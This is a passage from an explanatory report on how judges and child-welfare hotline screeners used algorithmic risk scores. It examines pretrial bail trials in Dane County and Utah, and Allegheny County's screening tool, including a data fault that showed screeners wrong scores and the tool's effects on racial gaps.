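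| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |
| Backlash | No | Yes |

Bail prevents a crime only in the "preventable" cases. In "backlash" cases, bail is counterproductive. For example, someone might commit a crime because raising the money left them desperate. Even a perfect risk score would give "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants the same high score, and "safe" and "backlash" defendants the same low one.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest if released, so a risk score would treat them alike. Bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% but leave the second's at 30%. If a new arrest counts as a harm of 100 and cash bail as a harm of 10, the first defendant's expected harm is 30 with release and 20 with bail, so bail is better. The second defendant's is 30 with release and 40 with bail, so release is better.

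Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score", which would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each type. A court would choose the decision with the best expected result, given how much it cares about crime, the harm of bail and setting bail needlessly. The researchers set out the mathematics and apply it to the Utah data, but they have not built a triage score for courts to use.

Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant gets only one decision. One way Imai and colleagues deal with this is to restrict how a court may value outcomes, so that the value of what happened and the value of what would have happened under a different decision add up. They can then calculate a policy's average result without knowing any individual's type.

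They also assume that, among defendants whose files look the same, those who got bail and those who didn't were equally risky. This is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because the researchers had the judges' files, including the officers' statements, which they compared with the help of a language model. But the model might miss a detail that worried a judge, in which case the defendants who got bail would be riskier than they appear.

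With these assumptions, the trial can't show definitively whether the PSA improved Utah's decisions, because the answer depends on how bad one considers each possible outcome. The more harm one attributes to cash bail, the better the judges with the PSA look, mainly because the PSA made them more lenient.

The argument also applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' forecast for New York, which concerned jail, a much stronger intervention than cash bail. The Dane County estimate that bail matters for only 5% of defendants suggests that better predictions may help much less when judges set cash bail than when they decide whether to jail someone.

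### Seeing the score in only some cases

In both trials, the same judges decided some cases with the PSA and others without it. Raji and Liu argue that this arrangement could change how people use a score. Judges like to treat cases consistently, so one who gets the PSA half the time might ignore it altogether. Or the judge might learn from the PSA which facts to look for, and then look for them in the other cases too. Either reaction would reduce the difference between the groups, so the trial would underestimate the effect of using the PSA in every case.

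Raji and Liu set out three models of what determines a judge's willingness to follow a recommendation they disagree with:

- **Exposure.** The judge becomes more willing as a larger share of cases comes with a score.
- **Capacity.** The judge becomes less willing after seeing many high-risk scores, because they can act on only so many.
- **Trust.** The judge becomes less willing after seeing the tool make mistakes.

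In the simplest exposure model, a judge never follows the tool until the share of cases with a score passes some threshold, and always follows it after that. If the threshold is 60%, a trial that provides scores in half of cases would find no effect, even though full adoption would have a large one. If the threshold is 40%, the same trial would correctly estimate the effect of full adoption.

The capacity and trust models imply a bias in the opposite direction. Using the tool in all cases instead of half would double the warnings and mistakes judges see, so they might follow it less after full adoption than they did in the trial.

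Raji and Liu use the Dane County data to simulate different trial designs, but the simulated judges behave as the models assume, so the paper shows only that the problem could occur. The increase in agreement in both trials shows that the judges weren't completely ignoring the PSA.

Imai and colleagues had considered the related possibility that a printout in one Dane County case might affect the decision in another. They therefore left out repeat arrests, and the evidence they report supports treating the remaining cases as independent. But this kind of check could miss a lesson that the commissioner learned early and applied to every later case.

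A better design would give different judges the score in different shares of their cases, including some who always get it and some who never do. This requires many judges, so it would have been impossible in Dane County if only one person was making the decisions.

### Two counties that adopted a tool for everyone

Studies of county-wide adoption avoid this problem but make it harder to tell what caused any change. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, began using the PSA in June 2014, and the research organization MDRC evaluated the results using more than 90,000 cases. *Study* (Smith, 2019), a summary for the University of North Carolina's School of Government, reports that the county released more defendants without a significant increase in missed court dates or new criminal charges.

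These results look better than Dane County's, but the PSA was only part of the reform. According to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*, the county adopted the PSA as part of a commitment to reduce unnecessary detention. The county trained judges, magistrates and court staff, and MDRC measured the combined effect of the PSA and related policy changes. Judges who had just been told that the county wanted fewer people in jail might have released more people even without a score. An official policy may also have protected them from some of the blame if a release went wrong, as Albright argues for Kentucky.

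Travis County, Texas, allows a cleaner comparison, though it used a different tool, the Ohio Risk Assessment System's pretrial assessment. According to *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018), the county had no research-based scores until January 14, 2013, when it began scoring more than 75% of people booked into jail. The county had not widely publicized the date, so people booked just before and just after the change should have been similar, apart from the scores.

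In the published version, Sloan and colleagues (2025) find that release without a payment rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%. These are relative changes, not percentage points, so the change in bail was no larger than the one in Utah. Violent crime before trial did not increase, but there was some suggestive evidence that nonviolent crime did. The drop in detention is the more notable difference from Dane County, where time in jail did not measurably change.

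How recommendations reached judges may explain part of this difference. In Travis County, pretrial officers often used the score to recommend release or detention, and they forwarded release recommendations to a judge. In Dane County, the printout pushed some decisions towards release and others towards cash bail.

Neither effect in Travis County lasted more than two months. The Dane County trial averaged its results over two and a half years, so a brief drop in detention at the start would have barely changed the average.

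## Allegheny County: call screeners who were shown wrong scores

For the first two and a half years that Allegheny County used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a software fault meant that call screeners often saw risk scores that were too low. They still sent many of the affected families for investigation, though they may not have noticed that anything was wrong. The fault provides evidence of what people do when a score is wrong. The trials in Wisconsin and Utah could not show this, and it would be unethical to show staff false scores as an experiment.

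### How the tool worked in 2016

Hotline staff could already look up a family's records in one county system, but used them inconsistently. They might give a father's recent jail term heavy weight in one referral and overlook it in the next. In 2014 the county asked for proposals to make better use of these records and chose a team of academics from New Zealand and California.

*Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version of the county's scoring tool. The team linked past referrals to records from child protection, the county jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefits, and mental health and addiction services. They tested more than 800 facts about the people named in a referral and kept 112.

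Ideally, the tool would have predicted what happens to a child if nobody steps in. The county's records couldn't show this, because staff had investigated about half of past referrals, and deaths from abuse were too rare to model. So the team chose two events that do appear in the records, each within two years of the call:

- **Placement:** the county removes the child from home, after screening the referral in.
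- **Re-referral:** someone reports the child again, after the county has screened the referral out.

Every child named in a referral got a ventile score for each event, but the screener saw only the highest score. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a referral with two children. The older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees 15. Taking the highest score raises the displayed scores, which averaged about 13.

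If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in". The screener then had to send the referral for investigation unless a supervisor waived the requirement. A high re-referral score did not trigger the label, so a screener could see a score of 19 without the label. The county chose 18 as the threshold to flag as many families as possible in which abuse had killed or critically injured a child. It would have flagged 49% of those families and about a quarter of all past referrals. Staff had closed a quarter of the flagged referrals without an investigation.

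Screeners took the call, looked up the records, and rated the risk and the child's immediate safety before they ran the tool and discussed the referral with a supervisor. The first version of the tool did not use the caller's allegations, which staff had often relied on most. A screener's own view and the score were therefore based on partly different information.

The score mattered only where staff had a choice. Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever a caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, which was the case in 17% of the county's reports in 2015. (The county has since revised the tool. It now predicts only whether a judge will order a child's removal within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).)

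### Missing records and missing labels

The tool pulled its inputs from live databases, and some of the queries wrongly returned zero. For example, a mother with four earlier referrals might have been scored as if she had none. After the county discovered the fault, it recalculated past scores from corrected inputs. Researchers could then compare the shown score, which the screener saw, with the assessed score, which the screener should have seen.

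An extended version of the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues covers 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017. The score shown to screeners was too low in 53% of them, correct in 22% and too high in 24%. A zero could presumably raise a score if the missing fact would have lowered the predicted risk. Only about 10% of the errors exceeded five points.

But even a small error could move a placement score below 18, so the fault had a much larger effect on the mandatory label. The table totals the counts in the extended version.

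| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Placement score really 18 or more | 891 | 1,958 |
| Placement score really below 18 | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault hid more than two-thirds of the labels that should have appeared. It hardly ever produced one that shouldn't have.

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that screeners did not know about the fault. The tool showed them a score but not the data behind it, so they couldn't see the wrong zeros in that data. But they could see the correct records in the look-up system they used on every call. The county fixed the fault in February 2019.

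### More investigations of high-risk families

In their original study, De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's launch, leaving out those in which staff had no choice. Screeners sent about 45% for investigation in both periods, probably because the agency already investigated as many families as it had staff for. But their choice of families changed. The share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among referrals with an assessed placement score of 18 or more, and fell among those with low and moderate scores.

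The extended version reports two checks of this result. Decisions followed the assessed score about equally closely in 2015 and in the first half of 2016, so the change did not continue an earlier trend. The change also appears among screeners who handled at least 500 referrals in each period, so staff turnover can't fully explain it.

The label can't be the main reason for the increase, because it wasn't shown for most of these referrals. The extended version reports that screeners investigated high-risk referrals at about the same rate with the label as without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two explanations. The scores shown for most of these referrals were too low but still fairly high, and using the tool may have led screeners to pay more attention to a family's history in general.

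A policy change may also have contributed. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign of one around the launch, but Vaithianathan and colleagues describe one in a footnote. Staff can visit a family before deciding whether to investigate, which the county calls a field screen. Until the launch, they had to do this before closing any referral that involved a child aged six or under. The new policy required visits for children aged three or under and for any family with a fourth referral in two years and no previous investigation. Families with that many referrals would tend to have high scores, and some may have been investigated because of what a worker saw during the visit, regardless of the score shown.

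The reported overall screen-in rate varies a lot between studies of the same hotline. The original study reports a steady 45%, while the extended version, which covers nearly the same months, reports a fall from 63% to 57%. The figures depend on how researchers identify the referrals that staff had to investigate and how they count children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the same analysis on two datasets. In the first, the screen-in rate seemed to rise by about ten percentage points after the launch. In the second, which used corrected data from the county, it barely changed. Comparisons within one analysis are therefore safer than comparisons between analyses.

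### Decisions on wrong scores

Screeners were much more likely to investigate a referral when its shown score was too low than they were to investigate other referrals with similar shown scores. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose assessed score was higher than the shown score, and about 30% of the others. These rates would have been similar if screeners had simply followed the shown score.

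Similarly, at the bottom of the scale, screeners investigated around 30% of the referrals with the lowest shown scores, but very few of those with the lowest assessed scores. Referrals that should have carried the mandatory label had about the same chance of being investigated however low the shown score was, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low. This suggests that screeners mostly avoided the kind of automation bias in which a screener closes a worrying referral because the tool has not flagged it.

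The evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. Except at the highest scores, screeners treated referrals with inflated scores much like correctly scored ones. When the mandatory label appeared, they investigated 66% of referrals, so supervisors must have waived the requirement for about a third. When the label was wrong, they investigated 57%. De-Arteaga and colleagues take the lower rate as a sign that staff recognised some of the wrong labels.

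But there were very few wrong labels. If the original study had about 41 of them, as the extended version did, the 95% range around 57% would run from about 42% to 72%, which includes 66%.

The extended version suggests the opposite, because it compares the wrongly labelled referrals with unlabelled ones instead of with other labelled ones. Screeners investigated the wrongly labelled referrals more often, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this suggestive but not conclusive evidence of automation bias. A screener might also doubt a label but decide that arguing with a supervisor wasn't worth it.

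### Did screeners correct the errors?

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the screeners as identifying underestimated risk and making "corrective overrides". This description suggests that screeners judged a score to be too low and disregarded it. The same results could arise without any screener considering whether the score was right.

Suppose two families each have a shown score of 13. The first family's score is correct. The second has six earlier referrals that the tool counted as zero, and its assessed score is 18. Suppose also that screeners never look at the score, and decide only from the records and what the caller tells them. If they investigate 30% of families like the first and 60% of families like the second, the investigation rate will be 30% for correct scores and 60% for scores that were too low. These rates are close to what the study found, yet no screener would have corrected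 for a wrong score.

Real screeners did pay some attention to the score, or their decisions would probably not have changed as much after the launch. But they probably also used their own judgement, since they rated each family's risk before they ran the tool. They are unlikely to have regularly noticed when scores ignored a family's history, given that the fault lasted two and a half years.

Comparing referrals with the same assessed score supports this reading. If screeners were only undoing the error, they would investigate an underestimated family with an assessed score of 16 as often as a correctly scored family with a 16. But in the extended version, the odds of an investigation were about 70% higher for the underestimated families, after accounting for allegation type, month and screener. So these families must have worried screeners for reasons that the assessed score didn't capture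 either.

One likely reason is that the errors were not random. A query can only miss records that exist, so the fault would have affected families with long records more than families with none. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they could partly predict the size of the error from the facts of the case, and they acknowledge that the families whose scores were too low may simply have been at higher risk.

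Some "errors" may not have been errors when the screener made the decision. The recalculation used later records, and by then the people linked to a referral could have changed. Suppose a screener sends a referral for investigation, and the investigator learns that the mother's new boyfriend, who has been in jail, is the likely abuser. The recalculated score would then include the boyfriend's record and come out higher. The study would count this as a case where the screener investigated even though the shown score was too low, when in fact the investigation itself raised the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that such changes affected scores much less than the zeros did, but they don't separate the two causes, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on the later changes.

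Even the assessed score predicts what callers and the agency will do rather than what is happening to the child, and it is often wrong. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but later found that this was too high because they had built and tested the model on some of the same families. They also found that a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives call the hotline repeatedly. A screener who closed such a referral would have departed from the assessed score but might well have been right.

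The best test would compare the underestimated families with similar families from before the launch, when screeners had no score. If screeners had investigated both groups equally often, the low scores would have done no harm. Nobody can run this test, because the county and the researchers don't know which earlier families the fault would have affected, since neither could reproduce it.

The extended version does contain one sign of harm. It compares referrals that should have had the mandatory label and that had the same assessed score and the same direction of error. Among these, the investigation rate was about four or five percentage points lower when the label was missing. If that difference held for all 1,958 missing labels, it would mean nearly 90 fewer investigations in 17 months. De-Arteaga and colleagues give more weight to the finding that screeners still investigated these referrals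 more often than correctly scored ones. But if the families were at higher risk to begin with, a correct label might have raised the rate further.

Screeners' decisions after the repair also fit the idea that they were judging the records for themselves. In the regressions by Cheng and Chouldechova, each extra point on the shown score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.6 percentage points during the fault and about 1.9 points afterwards. Screeners who had always gone by the records would appear to agree more with the score once it reflected those records. However, two months before the repair, the county had introduced a new version of the tool that took the allegation into account, which would also have brought the score closer to screeners' own views.

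### What investigators found

After a referral is screened in, a social worker visits the family and decides whether to accept it for services, which means the county opens a case and offers help. This gives a second opinion from someone who has met the family. The county did not intend the score to be used at this stage.

The difference between the two groups was larger at the investigation stage than at the hotline. Among investigated referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, social workers accepted more than half of the families whose score was too low and 15% of the others. In the extended version, the odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case were nearly three times as high for families whose risk was underestimated as for correctly scored families with the same assessed score.

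These figures are good evidence that many of the underestimated families needed attention, by the agency's standards. Closing their referrals because of a low score would have been a mistake. The figures are weaker evidence of how screeners knew, because the social workers could presumably see the same records and may have been influenced by the same long histories. Opening a case also adds new facts to the record, so the boyfriend problem applies here too.

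Overall, the share of investigated families accepted for services rose from 18% before the launch to 21% after it, and the share that investigators linked to an already open case rose from 19% to 23%. At 450 investigations per 1,000 referrals, the first increase means about 95 families accepted for services instead of 81. Screeners seem to have become somewhat better at choosing which families to investigate, but social workers may also have changed how readily they opened cases. The figures leave out families whose referrals were closed, so they don't measure how many children in need the screeners missed.

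### Experienced and newer screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners coped with the fault partly because they had learned to read the records before they had scores. If so, the protection might disappear as people who had only worked with the tool replaced experienced staff.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with 28,736 referrals that 76 screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. "Senior" screeners had worked on at least 300 referrals before the launch and at least 300 after it. "Junior" screeners started after the launch and handled at least 300. Everyone else counted as temporary. The first two columns of results below cover the whole period, and the last covers only referrals without the mandatory label from the period of the fault.

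| Screeners | Share of referrals | Rise in screen-in rate per point of shown score | Rise in screen-in rate when the score was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (11) | 41% | 0.8 points | 13.8 points |
| Junior (16) | 34% | 1.1 points | 14.8 points |
| Temporary (49) | 25% | 0.7 points | 14.0 points |

The estimates adjust for the month, the supervisor and what the referral said about the family. Without these adjustments, screeners of all kinds investigated underestimated referrals about 27 percentage points more often than correctly scored referrals that displayed the same score. Roughly half of that gap therefore reflects differences in the calls and in who was supervising.

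Junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior screeners' did. Moving from a score of 1 to a score of 20 raised a junior screener's chance of investigating by about 21 percentage points, and a senior screener's by about 15. Senior screeners also investigated more families at every score, by about six percentage points at a typical score of 13.

This pattern suggests that experienced staff trusted their own judgement over the tool, but the temporary screeners don't fit that explanation well. They followed the score no more closely than the senior screeners did, although many of them had presumably done the job for far less time. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners. The three groups' referrals had nearly the same average score, but a case can be complex in ways that the score doesn't measure. If senior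 screeners got more of the worrying calls, they would investigate more often even if they made decisions in the same way as everyone else.

Experience made no measurable difference to how screeners handled wrong scores. All three experience groups investigated underestimated referrals about 14 or 15 percentage points more often than correctly scored ones, so screeners did not need years of practice without the tool to avoid being misled by it. Reading the records, which everyone did on every call, explains this better than a skill at spotting bad scores would. However, junior screeners worked alongside senior colleagues and supervisors, and might have done worse in an office where nobody had worked without the tool.

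No group of screeners corrected much for scores that were too high. Across all screeners, the screen-in rate for these referrals was only about four points lower than for correctly scored ones. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that such errors may be harder to detect, or that staff worry more about missing a child in danger than about an unnecessary investigation. The type of error may also matter. When a score left out part of a family's history, the screener could read the missing entries in the records, but screeners had no such clue when a score was too high.

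These results don't show which group made better decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable measure of whether a child was being harmed, so they studied how closely decisions followed the score, not whether the decisions were right.

### The fault and the racial gap

The fault also made screeners appear to treat Black and white families at equal risk differently. White families were more likely to have a shown score that was too high, and Black families one that was too low, so families with the same shown score did not have the same assessed score. While the fault lasted, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children about 3.5 percentage points more often than referrals involving white children with the same shown score. Once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for the direction of the error, the gap shrank to 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

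The fault can't be the only source of such gaps, because one remained after the repair. From February to December 2019, when every score shown was correct, screeners investigated Black families about 5.5 percentage points more often than white families with the same score. This gap almost disappeared when Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the month, the supervisor, the allegations and other details of the referral. But those details may reflect racial bias, for example if callers report Black parents for things they would overlook in white parents. If so, adjusting for them would hide part of the problem.

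## Allegheny County: racial disparities and outcomes after adoption

Allegheny County wanted the AFST to help screeners miss fewer children at risk, send fewer low-risk families for investigation, and use the county's records more consistently. Before the tool, the county investigated almost half of the lowest-risk referrals, according to a 2024 research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The developers also expected fairer decisions. One of them, Emily Putnam-Hornstein, argued that such tools "can help guard against subjectivity and bias", according to the Associated Press's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022).

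Investigations shifted towards families with higher scores, but there is little evidence that screeners became more consistent. Researchers have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about race. One team found that workers narrowed a racial gap in the algorithm's scores, while another found that the algorithm narrowed a racial gap in the workers' decisions.

### The evaluation the county commissioned

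The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the first version of the tool, and its Department of Human Services described the results in *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The researchers compared about 31,000 children referred between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the first four months after the launch, when the tool could score a family only if the county already had a record of one of the children.

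The table compares their findings with the county's later review of the research.

| Aim | Evaluation, 2019 | County's review, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss fewer children at risk | Slightly more of the children screened out had a new referral within two months | Screeners investigated more of the highest-risk referrals |
| Fewer needless investigations | More investigations led to an open case or were followed by a new referral | Screeners investigated fewer of the lowest-risk referrals; the effect on open cases was unclear |
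| More consistent screeners | No gain detected | No new result |
| Smaller racial gaps | Smaller gap in open cases | Smaller gaps in investigations, open cases and removals |

New referrals of screened-out children rose mainly among those aged four to six. The county had just stopped requiring home visits for that age group, and that change is a more likely cause than the score. Staff rarely used the new rule on visits to families with repeated referrals, so that rule can't explain much of the shift towards high-scoring families.

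The improvement among investigated children is better evidence for the tool, because the investigators who opened cases didn't see the score. But the improvement weakened over time, especially for Black children.

Only 11 screeners handled enough referrals in both periods for the consistency test, so the test could have detected only a very large change. The county suggests the tool may not have helped because screeners had begun to make their own recommendations to supervisors at the same time, which left more room for individual differences. Its other explanation is that screeners often disagreed with the tool, investigating only 61% of the referrals in the "mandatory" range and as many as 31% of those rated low risk.

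In their second evaluation, in 2023, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the rate of opening cases had fallen by 20% among referrals where screeners could choose whether to investigate. The rate had fallen by a similar proportion among abuse reports, which the county must always investigate, so something other than the tool may have caused both declines.

Both evaluations measured what the agency did rather than whether children came to harm. In 2024 the county still listed a study of the tool's effect on child safety among its future tasks.

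### If the algorithm had decided alone

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical automated policy that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more and close the other cases. They chose 15 because the screen showed "high risk" from that score upwards and the policy would then investigate roughly as many children as workers did.

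The table shows the share of children who were investigated, according to the rerun by Stapleton and colleagues, which uses the county's corrected data and excludes referrals where staff had no choice.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The algorithm alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

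The racial gap in workers' actual decisions was less than half of what the automated policy would have produced. But the corrected data undermine one of the reasons for choosing a cutoff of 15. The automated policy would have investigated 58% of all children, while workers investigated about 47%, so a stricter cutoff would be a fairer comparison. The workers' gap would probably still be smaller. Investigating only the children flagged as mandatory, about a quarter of the total, would have produced a gap of 11.7 points. In the original data, the algorithm's gap was larger than the workers' at every cutoff from 10 upwards.

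Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, told the Associated Press that the simulation was a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how the county used the tool. That is true, and Cheng and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They ran the simulation because critics feared that a county might one day automate the screening decision to save money.

The title of the study suggests that workers recognised and corrected a bias. The counts in the original data suggest something less deliberate:

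- Among children whom the algorithm would have investigated, workers investigated about 68% of the Black children and 65% of the white children.
- Among those whom it would have screened out, workers investigated about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children.

If anything, workers were slightly harsher towards Black children than towards white children with the same recommendation, although the Black children in the first group also had higher scores on average. The gap narrowed because workers disagreed with the algorithm so often. More Black children had high scores, so frequent disagreement, even at random, would have narrowed the gap. If workers had disagreed with the recommendations at the same rates for both races, the gap would have been about five points instead of the nine in the original data.

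The study's finding that the algorithm was more accurate than the workers did not hold in the corrected data. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as accurate if the county removed the child within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a closed referral as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, the original accuracy rates were 51.0% for the algorithm and 46.5% for the workers. The corrected rates were 48.4% for the algorithm and 50.4% for the workers, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called more accurate.

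### What workers thought the score measured

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues watched nine screeners and four supervisors at work and interviewed them. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and too low if they had little. One screener explained that a family with private insurance sees private therapists, whose records never reach the county.

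This theory is partly right. The tool did use public mental health records, and Black families had more contact with county systems on average. But workers could easily be wrong about particular inputs. Some thought being on welfare raised a family's score. The county's analysis of the first version had found that benefit records went with a lower score for 45% of families, and the version in use by 2021 no longer included those records.

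Workers discounted the score most readily when a family's current situation seemed to matter more than its past. One screener wanted to close a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so there was little point in investigating the home. Another wanted to investigate a family with a score of 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, an earlier truancy case and serious dental problems. GroupLens' blog post about the study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes a worker as saying that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

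That remark is a mistake if the goal is to predict whether a court will remove the child within two years, since old records may well help. But most workers were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge, a child left alone or a parent under the influence of drugs. Several thought removal was a poor measure of abuse, partly because an investigation makes removal more likely. This is the omitted payoff problem again, and it means that many overrides are weak evidence about whether workers believed the prediction.

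Some workers said they didn't look at race when making these judgements. Five screeners said they considered it because they thought people reported Black families too readily, and one said that many such reports were "bogus". A supervisor described the smaller racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". The counts above fit that description better than they fit a deliberate correction.

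The interviews are weaker evidence about the decisions in the study because workers had made those decisions three to five years earlier, with a different version of the tool. The researchers also showed workers figures on the racial gap before asking about it, which may have encouraged workers to find explanations for it.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), by many of the same researchers, describes workers' experience of the tool. According to the summary of the paper in the county's 2024 review, screeners didn't know which facts went into the score or how much each one counted. Some reran the tool with slightly different information to see what would change, and one asked a researcher to explain how it worked.

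Some screeners felt pressure to follow the recommendation, or didn't want to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also felt that managers discounted their feedback. So a screener who follows the recommendation doesn't necessarily agree with it. In response, the county planned to train screeners on how the tool works and tell them which of their overrides had helped.

### Did the tool narrow the workers' gap?

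*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison of decisions before and after adoption. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the team that built the AFST, and they disclose that they still work with the county and have interests in a data analytics company. Rittenhouse did not help build the tool.

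The researchers used 79,725 referrals from January 2010 to September 2019 that screeners were free to close. They counted a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as white if it involved a white child and no Black child. To make scores comparable before and after the tool's launch in August 2016, they rescored all referrals from 2013 onwards with its third version. They then measured how much the racial gap in investigations changed after the launch.

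| Gap in investigations | Before the tool | Change after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All referrals | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Referrals with the same score and similar details | 6.4 points | −3.1 points |
| High-risk referrals (scores 18–20) | 9.2 points | −6.0 points |

Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the change mainly to the mandatory screen-in rule, which would reduce the opportunity for bias in the cases it covers. In their yearly estimates, the gap among high-risk referrals stayed narrower, while the overall gap fell sharply in 2016 and then widened again.

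The method assumes that the racial gap would have stayed the same without the tool, but the 2019 evaluation found that investigation rates were already falling faster for Black children than for white children before the launch. The gap was also unusually small in the spring of 2016, just before adoption. The earlier trend could therefore explain some of the overall change, but it is less likely to explain why the change was largest among high-risk referrals.

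The software fault also weakens the explanation based on the mandatory rule, because it hid most of the mandatory labels in the first 17 months. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the fault affected only a small fraction of referrals, but De-Arteaga and colleagues found that most scores from that period were wrong. If the gap narrowed in 2016 and 2017, something besides the label must have contributed, perhaps greater attention to family history.

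Earlier results were less favourable. In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished analysis in which the developers had found "no statistically significant effect" on the gap in investigations. The corrected data in the Cheng study show a fall of only 0.7 points, though they cover a shorter period and count children instead of referrals. There is reasonably good evidence that the tool reduced the gap among high-risk families, but only weak evidence of a lasting reduction across all families.

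Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that, among 29 screeners, the racial gap varied less from one screener to the next after adoption. But they included any screener with at least 20 calls in each period, and a gap calculated from 20 calls can easily be off by 20 points by chance. The result also concerns only differences by race, so it doesn't contradict the 2019 finding of no overall gain in consistency.

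### How both findings can be true

The two claims are based on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions of workers who had the tool with those the tool would have made alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with the decisions of workers who didn't have it. An invented example shows how a tool that would produce a large racial gap on its own can reduce a smaller gap in workers' decisions.

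Suppose a hotline receives 100 referrals about Black families and 100 about white families. The tool gives a high score to 60 of the Black families and 40 of the white families. If all the families with high scores were investigated, and no others, the gap in investigation rates would be 20 percentage points.

| | Black families investigated | White families investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
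| Workers without the tool | 36 high + 16 low = 52 | 20 high + 21 low = 41 | 11 points |
| Workers with the tool | 39 high + 12 low = 51 | 26 high + 18 low = 44 | 7 points |
| The tool alone | 60 high + 0 low = 60 | 40 high + 0 low = 40 | 20 points |

Without the tool, workers investigate 60% of high-scoring Black families and 50% of high-scoring white families. Among low-scoring families, they investigate 40% of Black families and 35% of white ones. With the tool, they investigate 65% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers, regardless of race. The overall gap between Black and white investigation rates falls from 11 points to 7, far below the 20 points it would be if workers followed the scores alone.

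The score narrows the gap by leading workers to treat families with the same score alike, but it also widens the gap by leading them to distinguish more sharply between high and low scores, because more Black families score high. If the workers in the example followed the tool more closely, and investigated 75% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers, the gap would return to 11 points. A county that pressed its staff to override the tool less often could therefore undo the reduction in the gap.

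Neither comparison shows how large the gap should be. If Black children in the county face more danger on average, for instance because more of their families are poor, some difference in investigations may be justified. But the records used to calculate the score may reflect biased reporting, in which case treating children with the same score alike would preserve the bias.

### Removals and missed cases

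For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues had a better comparison group, the abuse reports, because the score couldn't affect which of these families received a visit. They looked at whether the county removed a child within three months of the referral, and made the comparison in three steps:

1. Among the referrals that screeners could close, the gap in removals between Black and white families was about 3.5 percentage points before the tool. It then fell by 1.8 points.
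2. Among abuse reports, the gap fell by only 0.1 points over the same period.
3. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves a reduction of 1.7 points, about half of the original gap.

This design rules out anything that affected both kinds of referral equally, such as a general effort to remove fewer Black children. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a reduction of about 3.5 points to no reduction.

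The county's 2024 review gives larger numbers, taken from a 2023 draft of the same study. It reports that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk referrals by 83%, compared with 65% for high-risk referrals in the published article. For removals, the review reports a 73% reduction in the gap among investigated families, while the published article reports 48% among all referrals. The review also cites a 91% reduction in the gap in open cases, similar to the 92% in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation. The published article gives no estimate for open cases, so the evidence for that result comes from the draft and the commissioned evaluation.

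A smaller racial gap could mean that screeners now overlook Black children in danger or needlessly investigate white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore looked at missed cases, meaning referrals that screeners closed but that were followed by a removal within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of white referrals and from 3.02% to 2.70% of Black referrals, which the researchers interpret as a sign of better decisions for both groups.

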